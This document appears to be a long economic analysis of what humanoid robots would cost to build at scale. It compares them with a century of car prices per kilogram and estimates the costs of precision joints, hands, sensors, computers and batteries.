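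|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 52,640 | 52,640 |
| 1910 | 39,860 | 27,583 |
| 1914 | 44,242 | 20,424 |
| 1918 | 24,875 | 12,160 |
| 1930 | 20,702 | 7,896 |
| 1940 | 16,565 | 8,107 |

The quality-adjusted price fell by about 5% a year over the whole period, or 85% in total. Raff and Trajtenberg attribute roughly 60% of the fall to cheaper manufacturing and 40% to better cars. They consider the split crude because engineers often make a product cheaper to manufacture by improving its design.

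By 1914, the quality-adjusted price of cars had already fallen by 61%, but Ford's assembly line was less than a year old, so it is hard to attribute most of the decline to mass production. The 1910 sample includes 224 manufacturers, most of which must have built few cars of any one model. But total industry output was growing quickly, from 22,000 vehicles in 1904 to 127,000 in 1909 by Fabricant's count, and most of these companies bought their parts from outside suppliers. Those suppliers could reach much higher volumes than the carmakers, so volume may still have lowered the cost of cars by lowering the cost of their parts.

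Average prices fell by almost half between 1914 and 1918, when Ford was the only mass producer. Ford's own cars can't directly explain the drop, because the study counts every version on sale equally, however many people bought it, and Ford offered very few versions. Raff and Trajtenberg suggest that competition from Ford may have pushed other companies' prices down, and note that cars also became smaller, but they don't settle on a cause.

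Their best evidence for the effect of volume is the price of a Ford compared with similar cars. The Model T was small and simple, so it would have been cheap anyway. But in some early years it cost about 40% less than expected for a car of its size, power and equipment. That 40% is a reasonable estimate of the price advantage that Ford's methods and volume gave it over smaller rivals at the time. The advantage is large, but much smaller than the sevenfold fall in price per kilogram.

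After about 1930 the quality-adjusted price stopped falling. Fabricant compares the 1925 and 1935 models of an unnamed leading make whose dimensions match those of the Model T and Ford's later V8. Power rose from 20 to 90 horsepower, top speed doubled to 80 miles an hour, and the two-door sedan's weight rose by 42%. The 1935 car sold for a little over $500, or about $10 per kilogram in 2026 dollars, compared with $13 for the closed Model T. Buyers were getting much more power and speed for each dollar, but only slightly more mass.

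### From the 1950s to 2026

An ordinary car in the United States costs about as much per kilogram now as it did seventy years ago, after adjusting for inflation. A six-cylinder Chevrolet 210 sedan sold for about $1,820 in 1955 and weighed about 1,435 kg, which is roughly $16 per kilogram in 2026 dollars. A basic Toyota Corolla now costs around $23,000 and weighs about 1,340 kg, or $17 per kilogram.

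The average price of a new car has risen more than the price of a basic one. In 1975 the average new American car cost about $5,000 and weighed around 1,700 kg, or $18 per kilogram in 2026 dollars. The average new vehicle now sells for about $50,000 and weighs nearly two tonnes, or about $25 per kilogram. Much of the increase comes from buyers choosing large, well-equipped sport utility vehicles and pickup trucks.

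Safety rules explain little of the change in cost per kilogram. Marcia Tarbet, in a 2004 report for the US road-safety regulator, estimated that federal safety standards had added $839 and 125 pounds (57 kg) to the average 2001 car. That was about 4% of both its cost and its weight, so the cost per kilogram hardly changed. Emission controls and electronics raise it more. A catalytic converter, for example, contains precious metals but adds only a few kilograms. Air conditioning, automatic gearboxes and powered windows were expensive options or unavailable on a cheap car in 1955, and buyers now expect most of them.

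Carmakers continued to become more efficient. Raff and Trajtenberg extend their series to 1983 with later work by the economist Robert Gordon. Adjusted for inflation, the extended series falls about another 30% between 1940 and 1970, then levels off. The official US price index for new vehicles, which statisticians also adjust for quality, rose about 80% between 1983 and 2025, while overall consumer prices more than tripled. An equivalent car therefore became about 45% cheaper in real terms. Little of this decline appears in the price per kilogram because carmakers used the savings to build better cars.

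Chinese electric cars have brought prices per kilogram back down to the Model T's level. In 2020 the Wuling Hongguang Mini EV, a two-door car weighing 665 kg, went on sale in China from 28,800 yuan. Before tax that was about $5.50 per kilogram, or $7 in 2026 dollars. Since then, the main change has been that buyers get a better car for a similar price per kilogram. BYD's larger and better-equipped Seagull cost $7 to $8 per kilogram in early 2025, and in May 2025 BYD offered it at a promotional price of 55,800 yuan, just under $6 per kilogram before tax. Cheaper batteries helped lower prices, as the average pack fell from about $140 per kilowatt-hour in 2020 to a little under $110 in 2025. A price war also lowered them and became severe enough for the Chinese government to intervene. BYD may have made little or no money on the Seagull at its promotional price.

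A hand-cranked car from 1925 and a modern electric one both cost about $6 to $8 per kilogram. Both were built by very large, highly integrated companies selling basic cars in fierce competition. Raw materials account for only about $1.50 of the cost per kilogram, so a lower cost is physically possible, but a century of car making has not produced anything much cheaper.

The world's carmakers had built around 30 million vehicles by 1925 and have now built more than three billion, which is nearly seven more doublings. If costs had kept falling by 15% per doubling, as learning curves fitted to the Model T would have predicted, a car that cost $8 per kilogram in 1925 would now cost less than $3. Cars cost more than that today, but their quality-adjusted price did keep falling, by very roughly 17% for each doubling of world output since 1940. The learning therefore doesn't seem to have stopped,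 but buyers and regulators wanted better cars more than cheaper ones.

The Model T is therefore a precedent for a sevenfold fall in cost per kilogram over ten doublings. Ford started with a crude product, froze the design and sold it to people who had never owned a car. The same fall from Unitree's $250 per kilogram would bring a humanoid to about $36 per kilogram, still roughly twice what Tesla spends on its cars. Robot makers could repeat the fall only while customers accepted the same plain robot, and factory owners may not accept it if they can buy a more dexterous one the next year.

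## Adjusting for precision gears, screws, motors and hands

About half of a humanoid's mass is in its joints, and the gears, screws and motors inside them are much smaller than the ones in a car's engine and gearbox. Small, precise parts cost more per kilogram to make. Adjusting for this raises the car-based estimate for an 80 kg robot from $560–1,600 to roughly $2,300–4,800, before adding dexterous hands.

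### How much of a robot is joints

In 2022 Tesla showed six sizes of joint actuator for Optimus, weighing from 0.36 to 2.26 kg. They average 1.3 kg, so the 28 actuators in the robot's body would weigh about 37 kg if Tesla used each size equally often. That is half the mass of a 75 kg robot. The battery, hands, wiring and computer leave perhaps a quarter of the robot's mass for the frame and covers.

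By contrast, more than half the weight of a 1,500 kg petrol car is plain structure and fittings, such as the pressed steel body, doors, seats, glass and wheels. The engine, gearbox, steering, driveline and wheel bearings weigh very roughly 300 kg, or a fifth of the total.

A robot's cost is also concentrated in its joints. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts actuators at 40% to 60% of a humanoid's parts cost, and structure at only 5% to 10%.

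According to the translation by saranormous, mechanical parts (machined, cast and moulded pieces and fasteners) made up 48% of Unitree's spending on materials between January and September 2025, while unshaped metal and other basic materials made up 1%. If its humanoids have the same mix as its other products, each contains about $3,500 of mechanical parts, or $100 per kilogram of robot. That is more than five times what Tesla spends per kilogram on a complete car.

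### Motors and reducers

Most humanoid joints use a frameless motor, which is a rotor and a stator without their own housing or shaft. The stator is a ring of steel teeth wound with copper wire, and its changing magnetic field turns a rotor lined with permanent magnets. *Industry Overview*, a chapter of a draft Hong Kong listing document that draws on Frost & Sullivan research, lists the main raw materials as neodymium magnets, enamelled copper wire and silicon steel sheet. Neodymium magnets contain a rare-earth metal and are very strong for their weight.

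Motors are the least demanding part of the joint to make. Makers stamp and stack the steel sheets, wind the wire and glue in the magnets. The gap between rotor and stator is usually a few tenths of a millimetre, so an error of a few hundredths does little harm. A half-kilogram motor sells for very roughly $50 to $150, or $100 to $300 per kilogram, while the drive motor of an electric car costs perhaps $10 to $15 per kilogram. The materials and production steps are much the same, so higher volume should remove much of the difference. Magnet supply could limit this, since McKinsey estimates that China has about 90% of the world's capacity to process magnets.

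A motor this small spins fast but produces little torque, so most joints also need a reducer. Denain and Rivière describe three types. Their component figures imply a fairly basic humanoid with 6 planetary, 4 cycloidal and 12 strain-wave reducers.

**Planetary reducers** have a central gear that drives several smaller gears around the inside of a toothed ring. Makers cut the teeth on widely available machines and grind the better ones, typically to within 10 or 20 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre). *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026), the SemiAnalysis study that estimated the G1's margin, describes these reducers as central to Unitree's low costs. Unitree pairs a large motor with a simple planetary reducer that multiplies the turning force less than twentyfold. This arrangement, known as quasi-direct drive, can be up to 80%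 cheaper than a strain-wave design and wastes less energy.

Unitree's Go2, which has 12 joints and sells for $1,600, gives an idea of what such a joint costs. If Unitree earns its average quadruped margin on the Go2, and if joints make up 50% to 70% of the cost of its parts, as Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate for humanoids, each joint costs $30 to $40. A joint of this size weighs about half a kilogram, so the cost is $60 to $80 per kilogram, including the motor and its electronics. The true figure could be twice as high if Unitree makes little money on the basic model.

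**Cycloidal reducers** replace the small gears with a lobed disc that wobbles inside a ring of pins. Each turn of the motor advances the disc by one lobe. Many lobes share the load, so the reducer withstands shocks well, but the disc and pins must fit to within a few micrometres or the joint will have play. The large versions in industrial arms cost very roughly $50 to $100 per kilogram in China. Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) predicts that humanoid makers will move towards cycloidal reducers, but estimates that the new designs need another one to three years to mature.

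**Strain-wave reducers**, also called harmonic drives, are the most difficult to make. An oval plug turns inside a thin, flexible steel cup with teeth on the outside, and pushes those teeth into a rigid toothed ring at two opposite points. The cup has slightly fewer teeth than the ring, so it creeps backwards as the plug turns:

reduction ratio = teeth on the cup ÷ (teeth on the ring − teeth on the cup)

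With 200 teeth on the cup and 202 on the ring, the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint. One light part can therefore do what an ordinary gearbox does in several stages, with almost no play. But the cup bends twice on every turn of the motor. At 2,000 turns a minute, that is 240,000 times an hour, and a small flaw in the steel can grow into a crack. Knuhtsen and colleagues count about 13 production steps, including tooth cutting to within micrometres and several hours of heat treatment.

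Even so, these reducers have become fairly cheap. Laifual Drive's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) reports that the Chinese maker shipped 239,500 units at an average cost of 351 yuan ($51), down from 482 yuan a year earlier. The cost probably fell mostly because Laifual doubled its output and now cuts the core parts in under 15 minutes. The company attributes part of the fall to smaller models, but their share of shipments rose only from 5% to 11%, too little to explain much of it. The usual sizes weigh 0.5 to 1 kg with their output bearing, so the reducers cost $50 to $100 per kilogram to make.

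Most other buyers pay more. Gasgoo's *Laifual Drive Launches IPO, Plans to List on June 30* reports that Laifual sold its reducers for an average of 571 yuan ($83) in 2025. The market shares in the same article imply that its larger Chinese rival, Leaderdrive, charged about 950 yuan ($138). Leaderdrive's reducers sometimes cost a third as much as those from Japan's Harmonic Drive, which could therefore cost about $400 each.

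A typical humanoid has 14 to 20 strain-wave reducers, according to Gasgoo. At Laifual's manufacturing cost, these would total $710–1,020, about what the whole robot would cost at the car benchmark.

### Screws and bearings

In some robots, a rod that lengthens and shortens like a human muscle bends the knee or ankle. The motor turns a screw, which moves a nut along it. In a planetary roller screw, several threaded rollers between the screw and the nut spread the load over many points of contact. A ball screw uses steel balls instead, which are easier to make but carry less load for their size.

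A maker turns the screw shaft on a lathe, then hardens it, grinds it to size and grinds the thread. EMAG's *Machining of Screw Shafts for Planetary Roller Screws* describes separate machines for turning, grinding and thread grinding. A common accuracy grade allows the nut's position to be off by up to 23 µm over 300 mm of travel. The rollers also have to match each other closely, because a slightly oversized roller carries more than its share of the load and wears out early.

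Roller screws have the widest range of reported prices of any robot part. Holistic News' *The Great Game for a Small Screw* cites J.P. Morgan data that price one screw at $1,350 to $2,700, and says an average humanoid needs 40 or more. That screw count looks too high, since Roland Berger counts only 25 to 35 actuators in a humanoid's body, and many of them rotate. The price can't hold at high volume either, because Optimus has about 14 linear joints, and at $1,350 each their screws would use up nearly all of Tesla's $20,000 target for the robot. In KGG's *The Rise of Chinese Humanoid Robots*, a Chinese screw maker puts its foreign rivals' precision screws at more than 5,000 yuan, or about $725. A screw for a humanoid weighs well under a kilogram, so even this lower price is above $1,000 per kilogram.

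Bearings are a more encouraging example. The balls in an ordinary ball bearing are round to within a fraction of a micrometre, a tighter tolerance than anything in a reducer. Yet a 100-gram bearing costs only $1 to $2 ($10 to $20 per kilogram), because factories make tens of billions of bearings a year in standard sizes. Robot joints also use thin crossed-roller bearings, which hold a limb steady against forces from several directions. These sell in much smaller numbers and can cost ten times as much per kilogram.

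### Why tighter tolerances cost more

A lathe can quickly cut a shaft to within 50 µm of the intended size. To get within 5 µm, the maker usually has to harden the shaft and then grind off a few micrometres at a time so that heat doesn't distort the metal. The maker also has to measure more shafts and discard more. Junker, which makes grinding machines, says robot drives also need a smooth surface to run quietly.

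Engineers describe this with a cost-tolerance function. Sutherland and Roth used a general form in 1975:

cost = A + B ÷ T^k

Here T is the tolerance, A is the cost of the material and rough shaping, B measures how hard the part is to finish, and k measures how steeply the cost rises. Spotts used k = 2 in 1973, and Chase and Greenwood used k = 1 in 1988.

If a small gear costs $2 before finishing and $3 in total at a tolerance of 20 µm, the two versions of the function give very different costs for a more precise gear.

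| Tolerance | Cost if k = 1 | Cost if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 µm | $3 | $3 |
| 10 µm | $4 | $6 |
| 5 µm | $6 | $18 |
| 2 µm | $12 | $102 |

These numbers are illustrative. In a real factory, the cost also jumps when the maker has to switch processes, for example from cutting gear teeth to grinding them.

Scrap adds up over a long series of steps. If each of the 13 steps in making a strain-wave reducer spoils 2% of the parts, only 77% survive. If the maker finds the faults only at the final inspection, it pays to make 1.3 reducers for every good one. Cutting the losses to 0.5% per step would raise the survival rate to 94%.

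High volume can make A and B much smaller, although tighter tolerances still cost more. A company that makes ten million identical gears can buy dedicated grinders, measure every part automatically and correct a machine before it drifts out of tolerance. Bearing makers did this long ago, but reducer makers have only started to. Denain and Rivière see no physical barrier to it, since reducers need far looser tolerances than computer chips.

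### Hands

Hands combine the problems of all these parts at a smaller size. A human hand can move in 20 to 27 independent ways, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*, and a robot hand that copied it would need a motor for each. Many designs put the motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with cords, called tendons. Others use fewer motors by linking several finger joints.

McKinsey counts 28 actuators in the latest Optimus's body and 50 in its two hands combined. Denain and Rivière give 50 for each hand, but McKinsey's figure is more plausible because 25 per hand is close to the human number. Even by McKinsey's lower count, the hands contain nearly two-thirds of the robot's actuators in a few per cent of its mass.

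Current prices reflect how hard these parts are to make and how few are produced. A pair of three-fingered hands adds $12,000 to the price of a G1 and weighs less than 2 kg, so it sells for over $6,000 per kilogram. Roland Berger projects that by 2035 the hands of an advanced humanoid will cost its maker $1,400 and all its body actuators will cost $4,000.

Today's advanced hands also wear out in less than a year of high-volume work, according to Roland Berger. If that didn't improve, a robot that worked for three years would need at least three sets. Those would cost $4,200 even at the 2035 price, more than all the other joints in its body.

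### Precision parts that car makers already buy

The objection that a robot has more motors and joints than a car is right about motors per kilogram, but not about the total number of motors. An ordinary modern car has 30 or 40 small electric motors to move its windows, mirrors, seats, wipers and pumps. A 1,500 kg car with 40 motors has one for every 38 kg, while a 75 kg robot with 28 has one for every 2.7 kg, about fourteen times as many per kilogram.

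The usual reply is that carmakers already buy very precise parts at low prices. A fuel injector has a moving needle that fits its guide to within a few micrometres. An automatic transmission contains several planetary gear sets with hardened, finely finished teeth. Many electric steering systems use a ball screw to turn the wheels left and right. The car-part prices below are rough estimates of what a carmaker pays its suppliers.

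| Part | Approximate mass (kg) | Cost or price | Dollars per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ball bearing | 0.1 | $1–2 | 10–20 |
| Automatic transmission | 80–90 | $1,000–1,500 | 11–19 |
| Car window motor with gear | 0.5 | $10 | 20 |
| Electric steering gear with ball screw | 12–16 | $250–400 | 16–33 |
| Petrol fuel injector | 0.05 | $10–20 | 200–400 |
| Strain-wave reducer (Laifual Drive's cost) | 0.5–1 | $51 | 50–100 |
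| Go2 joint (estimated cost) | 0.5 | $30–40 | 60–80 |
| G1 joint (estimated cost) | 0.6–0.8 | $155–270 | 260–360 |
| Foreign roller screw | under 0.7 | over $725 | over 1,000 |
| Pair of three-fingered G1 hands | under 2 | $12,000 | over 6,000 |

The G1 figure is based on the same 50% to 70% share of the $8,976 that Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate for all the robot's parts, and on the assumption that its joints make up half its mass.

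The automatic transmission is the best evidence for the car benchmark because it is full of precision gears yet costs about as much per kilogram as the rest of the car. If a robot's joints cost the same per kilogram, the benchmark wouldn't need adjusting for them, even though they make up half of the robot and comparable parts make up only a fifth of the car.

Fuel injectors are the best evidence that mass production alone does not bring precision parts down to a car's cost per kilogram. Factories make them by the hundred million, yet they still cost $200 or more per kilogram. Each injector is cheap, but its cost per kilogram is high because it is so light. A machine has to load, grind and measure a 50-gram part much as it does a 5 kg one. If those operations cost $10, they add $2 per kilogram to the large part and $200 per kilogram to the small one.

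High volume therefore makes a precise part cheap, but not necessarily cheap per kilogram. A robot joint has a mass of about 1.3 kg, far closer to the window motor than to the transmission. The window motor, a small motor with a gear, costs only $20 per kilogram, but its plastic gear is loose and it runs for a few seconds a day. A robot's joints need much less play and must run for much longer. A car that covers 200,000 km over its life at an average of 40 km/h runs for 5,000 hours, and a robot working two eight-hour shifts a day would pass that in about a year.

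### Car-parts makers that build robot joints

Several large car suppliers have decided their skills transfer to robots. McKinsey describes an unnamed automotive and industrial supplier that signed three partnerships for humanoid actuators in five months, with Neura Robotics, Humanoid and Leju Robotics. The description fits Schaeffler, a German bearing and transmission maker that has announced deals with Neura and Humanoid. Schaeffler also owns the Swedish company Ewellix, a leading maker of roller screws, which it acquired in 2022 according to KGG's *The Application of Planetary Roller Screws in Humanoid Robots and Market Development*.

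Hyundai Mobis, which makes electric steering systems, announced in January 2026 that it would supply actuators for Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid. Bosch has agreed to supply components to Neura and work with it on motors.

These deals support the claim that cars and robots need similar manufacturing skills. They are weaker evidence about cost, since a supplier may enter a new market because it expects to charge more there than carmakers will pay. McKinsey also notes that the companies are developing new parts for humanoids with their customers, which they wouldn't need to do if existing car parts were good enough.

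### Simpler designs

Robot makers can avoid some of these costs by leaving out the most difficult parts. A two-fingered gripper needs one motor, while a hand like Optimus's needs 25. Denain and Rivière note that the AI company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers, and that warehouse work and light manufacturing don't need full dexterity. Better software can partly make up for a clumsy hand, since a robot that plans well can use a special tool or a fixture. The robot will still struggle with jobs that require turning an object between the fingers, such as threading cable through a car body.

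Replacing the legs with wheels saves even more. The legs have 12 of the basic G1's 23 joints, and those joints tend to be the largest because they carry the whole robot. A wheeled robot with two arms and two grippers could do most work on a flat factory floor with about half as many precision joints. It couldn't climb ladders or cross rough ground, which matters if robots are also going to build the factories.

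Unitree's simpler joints use quasi-direct drive, which saves money on gears but requires more torque from the motor, so it heats up. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that a G1 carrying light boxes works for 10 to 15 minutes and then has to cool for 5 to 10, so it works 50% to 67% of the time. At 60%, a buyer needs five robots to do the work of three that never overheat. The simpler joints are still worthwhile if they really are 80% cheaper, but the saving per hour of work is smaller than the saving per robot. *Industry Overview* describes direct-drive joints that have no reducer, but recommends them mainly for light jobs such as household cleaning.

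Robot makers can also reuse a few joint designs. McKinsey recommends sealed modules that contain the motor, gears, sensor and electronics, in sizes shared across several robots. If each robot needs 28 joints in four sizes, building 100,000 robots a year requires an average of 700,000 joints of each size. Joint makers could therefore reach automotive volumes well before robot makers do.

### The size of the correction

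Based on Laifual's reducers and the Go2's joints, $50 to $100 per kilogram seems a reasonable estimate for joints at automotive volumes. Companies are already close to that range while making only hundreds of thousands of units a year, which leaves room for further savings, but full-size joints that last for years will need better materials and bearings. An 80 kg robot has about 40 kg of joints, which would cost $2,000 to $4,000. The top of that range equals Roland Berger's projection for 2035.

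If the other 40 kg costs as much per kilogram as a car, or $7 to $20, it adds $280 to $800. The total is then about $2,300 to $4,800, or $29 to $60 per kilogram, three to four times the uncorrected estimate. Dexterous hands would add $1,400 at Roland Berger's price, while a pair of grippers might add $100 or $200.

Todd's correction doubled his figure of $7 per kilogram. For that to be enough, joints would have to cost $21 per kilogram, about the same as a car's window motor. Joints could reach that price if robot makers settled on a few standard designs and accepted some play in the gears, but no one has yet made one at that price that can carry a robot's weight all day.

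## Adjusting for electronics, sensors and batteries

The cost of a robot's computer, cameras and force sensors depends on the robot's tasks and very little on its weight. At automotive volumes, they would add roughly $600–$3,700 to the cost of an 80 kg robot. Most of the uncertainty comes from the computer and the force sensors.

### Why the car benchmark misses these costs

A machine's cost has one part that grows with its mass and one that doesn't:

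C = v × m + F

A car of mass M costs k = v + F/M per kilogram, where v is the cost per kilogram of parts such as the frame and covers, and F is the cost of parts a machine needs whatever its size. Multiplying k by a robot's mass m gives v × m + F × (m/M), so the benchmark includes only a fraction m/M of the fixed cost. For an 80 kg robot and a 1,500 kg car, that fraction is about 5%. If both machines need the same $3,000 computer, the benchmark includes only $160 for the robot's computer.

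The same computer adds $2 per kilogram to the car and $38 per kilogram to the robot. An average car costs about $13 per kilogram to make, so the computer would raise the car's cost by about 15%. At $13 per kilogram, an 80 kg robot would cost $1,040, about a third of the computer's price.

Cars contain a lot of electronics, but spread over a much larger mass. The wiring, screens, sensors, control units and other electronics in an ordinary petrol car are worth very roughly $3,000, or about 15% of the car's cost. Around $800 of this is chips, since carmakers and their suppliers buy about $70 billion of chips a year for 90 million vehicles.

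An electric car needs perhaps another $1,500 of electronics to drive the motor and charge the battery. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the battery at 30% to 40% of an electric car's parts cost, but add that the share has since fallen. At $110 per kilowatt-hour, a 70 kWh pack costs $7,700, or 22% of what Tesla spends on a car.

### The onboard computer

Most humanoid makers buy their main computer as a ready-made module. According to McKinsey, the most common choice is NVIDIA's Jetson range. The newest Jetson modules, Thor, are meant for humanoids and similar machines. The older Orin modules are slower but still widely used. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%* lists prices for orders of at least 1,000, before and after an increase in July 2026.

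| Module | Memory (GB) | Earlier price | July 2026 price | Increase per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thor T5000 | 128 | $2,999 | $4,999 | $16 |
| Thor T4000 | 64 | $1,999 | $2,999 | $16 |
| AGX Orin 64GB | 64 | $1,599 | $2,999 | $22 |
| AGX Orin 32GB | 32 | $899 | $1,799 | $28 |
| Orin NX 16GB | 16 | $599 | $999 | $25 |

NVIDIA did not explain the increase, but observers attributed it to the price of memory. The prices of the two Thor modules rose by the same amount per gigabyte of memory, which supports this explanation.

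Prices also vary between sellers. A buyer on NVIDIA's developer forum reports distributor prices of $3,800 and $5,300 for two part numbers of the T5000 (*There are 2 versions of T4000 and T5000 modules*).

Memory was scarce throughout 2026 because AI data centres were buying so much of it. Connect Tech, which sells equipment built around Jetson modules, reports that the price of DRAM, the usual type of working memory, rose by 50% to 55% in one quarter and that supply would grow by only 16% over the year. NVIDIA's *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026) attributes an increase in the price of a small desktop AI computer, from $3,999 to $4,699, to memory supply. The prices of some cheaper single-board computers rose even faster, quadrupling since 2024, according to CNX Software's *NVIDIA phases out several Jetson modules due to high LPDDR4 RAM prices* (2026).

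Robot makers have responded by using less memory. According to the Chinese technology news report *英伟达推出全新Jetson Thor计算机，搭配智能体技能，大幅压缩机器人内存使用量* (智东西, 2026), the humanoid makers UBTech and Agile Robots cut their software's memory use by 15 GB and could then move from the 64 GB Orin to the 32 GB version. At July prices, that saves $1,200 per robot.

The same report describes the T3000, a Thor module due in early 2027 that has 32 GB of memory but runs AI models about as fast as the T5000. ServeTheHome expects it to cost less than the $3,000 T4000. If so, the price of that much computing will fall by over 40%, at least for software that fits in the smaller memory. The 2026 prices are therefore a poor guide to the long-run cost of a robot's computer.

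Some robots also need much less computing power. The market researcher TrendForce, quoted in I-Connect007's *NVIDIA Jetson Thor Targets Advanced Humanoid Applications*, expects makers of robots for simple tasks to keep using cheaper chips. In 2025, electronic components made up 22% of Unitree's spending on materials, according to its accounts. If the share is the same for its humanoids, the average one contains about $1,600 of electronic components, including the circuits in every joint, which is too little for a main computer as expensive as a Thor.

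Driver-assistance systems in cars give another indication of what a robot's computer would cost at high volume. In early 2025 BYD began selling the Seagull with a system that has about a dozen cameras and performs roughly 100 trillion operations a second. The whole car sold for about $10,000, so the system is unlikely to have cost BYD more than $1,000. Roland Berger estimates that a humanoid needs at least 200 trillion operations a second. At automotive volumes, $500 to $2,000 seems reasonable for the robot's computer. The lower figure assumes fairly modest software, and the higher one is about what a 32 GB Orin costs now.

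### Cameras, encoders and motor drives

Suppliers publish few prices for the other electronics, so these figures are rough estimates. A small camera costs $5 to $20 in the quantities that phone makers buy, and a more rugged one for a car costs $20 to $50. A depth camera, which also measures the distance to each point in the picture, sells for $300 or more in small orders. The robot also needs a motion sensor to keep its balance. A complete set of these parts might cost $300 to $1,000 today and $100 to $300 at automotive volumes.

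Each joint needs encoders, which measure its angle. Unitree's prospectus describes two magnetic encoders per joint. Usually, one measures the motor's angle so that the electronics can time the current in its windings. The other measures the limb's angle, which can't be reliably inferred from the motor's because the gears have play and bend. A robot with 28 joints would need 56 encoders. The simplest magnetic chips cost a few dollars each, while high-resolution encoders can cost $50 or more.

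A motor drive is a circuit board that switches current through the motor's windings thousands of times a second. An industrial drive often costs $200 or more. At that price, drives for 28 joints would cost at least $5,600. Unitree's drives must be far cheaper, since an entire joint in its Go2 quadruped costs an estimated $30 to $40. At $10 to $20 each, 28 drives would cost $280 to $560.

### Force and touch sensors

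A six-axis force sensor measures how hard something pushes in three directions and twists around three axes. It contains a piece of metal that bends very slightly under load, with gauges that turn the bending into voltages. With six gauge signals, the sensor calculates the load as follows:

load = A × voltages

Here A is a table of 36 numbers. No two sensors bend in exactly the same way, so the maker has to apply a series of known loads to each sensor and calculate a separate table for it. McKinsey describes this calibration as demanding and says that makers have automated little of the production.

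Chinese six-axis sensors cost very roughly $500 to $1,500 each, and those from established Western brands often cost several thousand. A humanoid with one in each wrist and ankle would need four, costing $2,000 to $6,000 at Chinese prices.

Some robots can do without force sensors by estimating force from motor current. The turning force at a joint is roughly proportional to the current multiplied by the gear ratio, but friction in the gears hides small forces. The method works best with little gearing, which is another advantage of Unitree's simple joints. It is less suitable for delicate assembly, where the robot has to detect light contact at the end of a long arm.

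Touch sensors are at an even earlier stage. Roland Berger estimates that human-level touch would take more than 100 sensors in each hand. McKinsey finds that there is no standard design and that start-ups and research companies make many of the leading products. Roland Berger's cost for hands already includes touch sensing, so adding these sensors to an estimate that uses it would count them twice.

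### The battery

Among these components, the battery is the main one whose cost scales with mass. Since a car's pack costs about as much per kilogram as the rest of the car, the benchmark gives roughly the right cost for a robot's battery. At car prices, a pack of one to three kilowatt-hours would cost $110 to $330.

Small packs cost more per kilowatt-hour because each one still needs a case, connectors and a circuit to protect the cells. A 2 kWh pack might therefore cost $220 to $400 at high volume and $400 to $1,000 today. McKinsey puts the battery at 5% to 10% of parts that cost at least $30,000, which implies that robot makers pay even more, at least $1,500.

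Weight limits the battery more than cost does. If an 80 kg robot uses 400 watts on average, a 2 kWh pack lasts five hours. Roland Berger reports that current robots run for two to eight hours and that the industry's target for 2028 is 16 hours. At 400 watts, that would take a 6.4 kWh pack, which would cost about $700 at car battery prices but weigh around 40 kg, half as much as the robot. Swapping packs during the day is more practical.

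The computer also drains the battery. NVIDIA's *Jetson Thor Developer Kit* lists a power range of 40 to 130 watts, so at maximum power it would use almost a third of the robot's 400 watts.

### Which parts would get cheaper with volume

Robots will do little to lower the price of parts that other industries already buy in large numbers. Denain and Rivière put yearly production at 7 billion cameras, 31 billion of the tiny mechanical sensors used in phones and cars, and 2 billion kWh of batteries. Building a million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the cameras. Robot makers can still pay less than they do now by ordering more and using standard parts, but they can't expect a new learning curve from their own demand.

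Large numbers of robots could raise memory prices. The world makes very roughly 40 billion GB of DRAM a year. Ten million robots with 64 GB each would need less than 2% of that, but a billion would need more than a full year's output.

Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders have much more room to get cheaper. Denain and Rivière estimate that current world production of either would supply only about 1.25 million humanoids a year. At a 20% learning rate, a hundredfold increase in cumulative output cuts costs by 77%, which would bring a $500 to $1,500 force sensor down to about $115 to $340.

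Drones are an encouraging precedent for robots. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that the price of satellite-positioning (GPS) units fell from $800 in 2003 to under $14 in 2013, and that flight controllers fell from $2,000 to $400 between 2006 and 2011. They credit the electronics industry that grew up around smartphones in Shenzhen, whose production volume also lowered costs for drone makers. McKinsey argues that six-axis force sensors get little such help from cars or consumer electronics. Robot makers may have to pay for most of the production needed to bring the price of these sensors down.

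Trade rules could keep prices higher outside China. Roland Berger estimates that American technology restrictions and export controls add a premium of two to three times to critical components. It also lists 13 components that robot makers may no longer be able to get from Chinese suppliers.

### Running the AI somewhere else

A robot could use a cheaper computer if a server did most of its computing. Some of the computing has to stay on board because the control loop, in which the robot senses its position and corrects its movements, takes only 5 to 10 milliseconds, according to Roland Berger. A distant data centre can take 100 milliseconds to reply, and a robot walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 15 cm in that time. Deloitte also says that onboard computing lets a robot make safety-critical decisions without depending on the cloud. Slower work, such as planning the next task, could run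 on a server in the same factory.

Sharing a server saves money mainly because many robots can use one copy of an AI model. Twenty robots that each store their own copy of a 60 GB model need 1,200 GB of memory in total, while a shared server needs 60 GB plus some working memory for each robot.

Suppose a $30,000 server can handle twenty robots, at $1,500 each, and each robot keeps a $399 Jetson module for balance and emergencies. The total is about $1,900 per robot, compared with $2,999 for a T4000. Sharing saves about a third, but most of the remaining cost is now in the server, and an estimate of what a robot workforce costs still has to include it. The memory shortage also affects servers. Fortune (2026) reported in August that companies building servers with NVIDIA's chips had warned large data-centre operators of price increases.

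### The size of the correction

The table gives rough costs for an 80 kg robot with 28 joints, a 2 kWh battery and an onboard main computer. The lower figure for force sensors at automotive volumes assumes that the robot has none.

| Part | Price in 2026 | Cost at automotive volumes |
|---|---|---|
| Onboard computer | $1,800–5,000 | $500–2,000 |
| Cameras and motion sensor | $300–1,000 | $100–300 |
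| Four six-axis force sensors | $2,000–6,000 | $0–1,400 |
| 56 encoders | $300–2,200 | $100–300 |
| 28 motor drives | $800–5,600 | $300–600 |
| 2 kWh battery | $400–1,000 | $220–400 |
| Wiring and connectors | $200–500 | $100–200 |
| Total | $5,800–21,300 | $1,300–5,200 |

Unitree is already within the range in the last column. It spends the $1,600 per humanoid on electronic components and about the same on electrical materials such as batteries and wire, roughly $3,200 in all. Its robots weigh less than 80 kg, but most of these parts should cost little more in a robot of that size.

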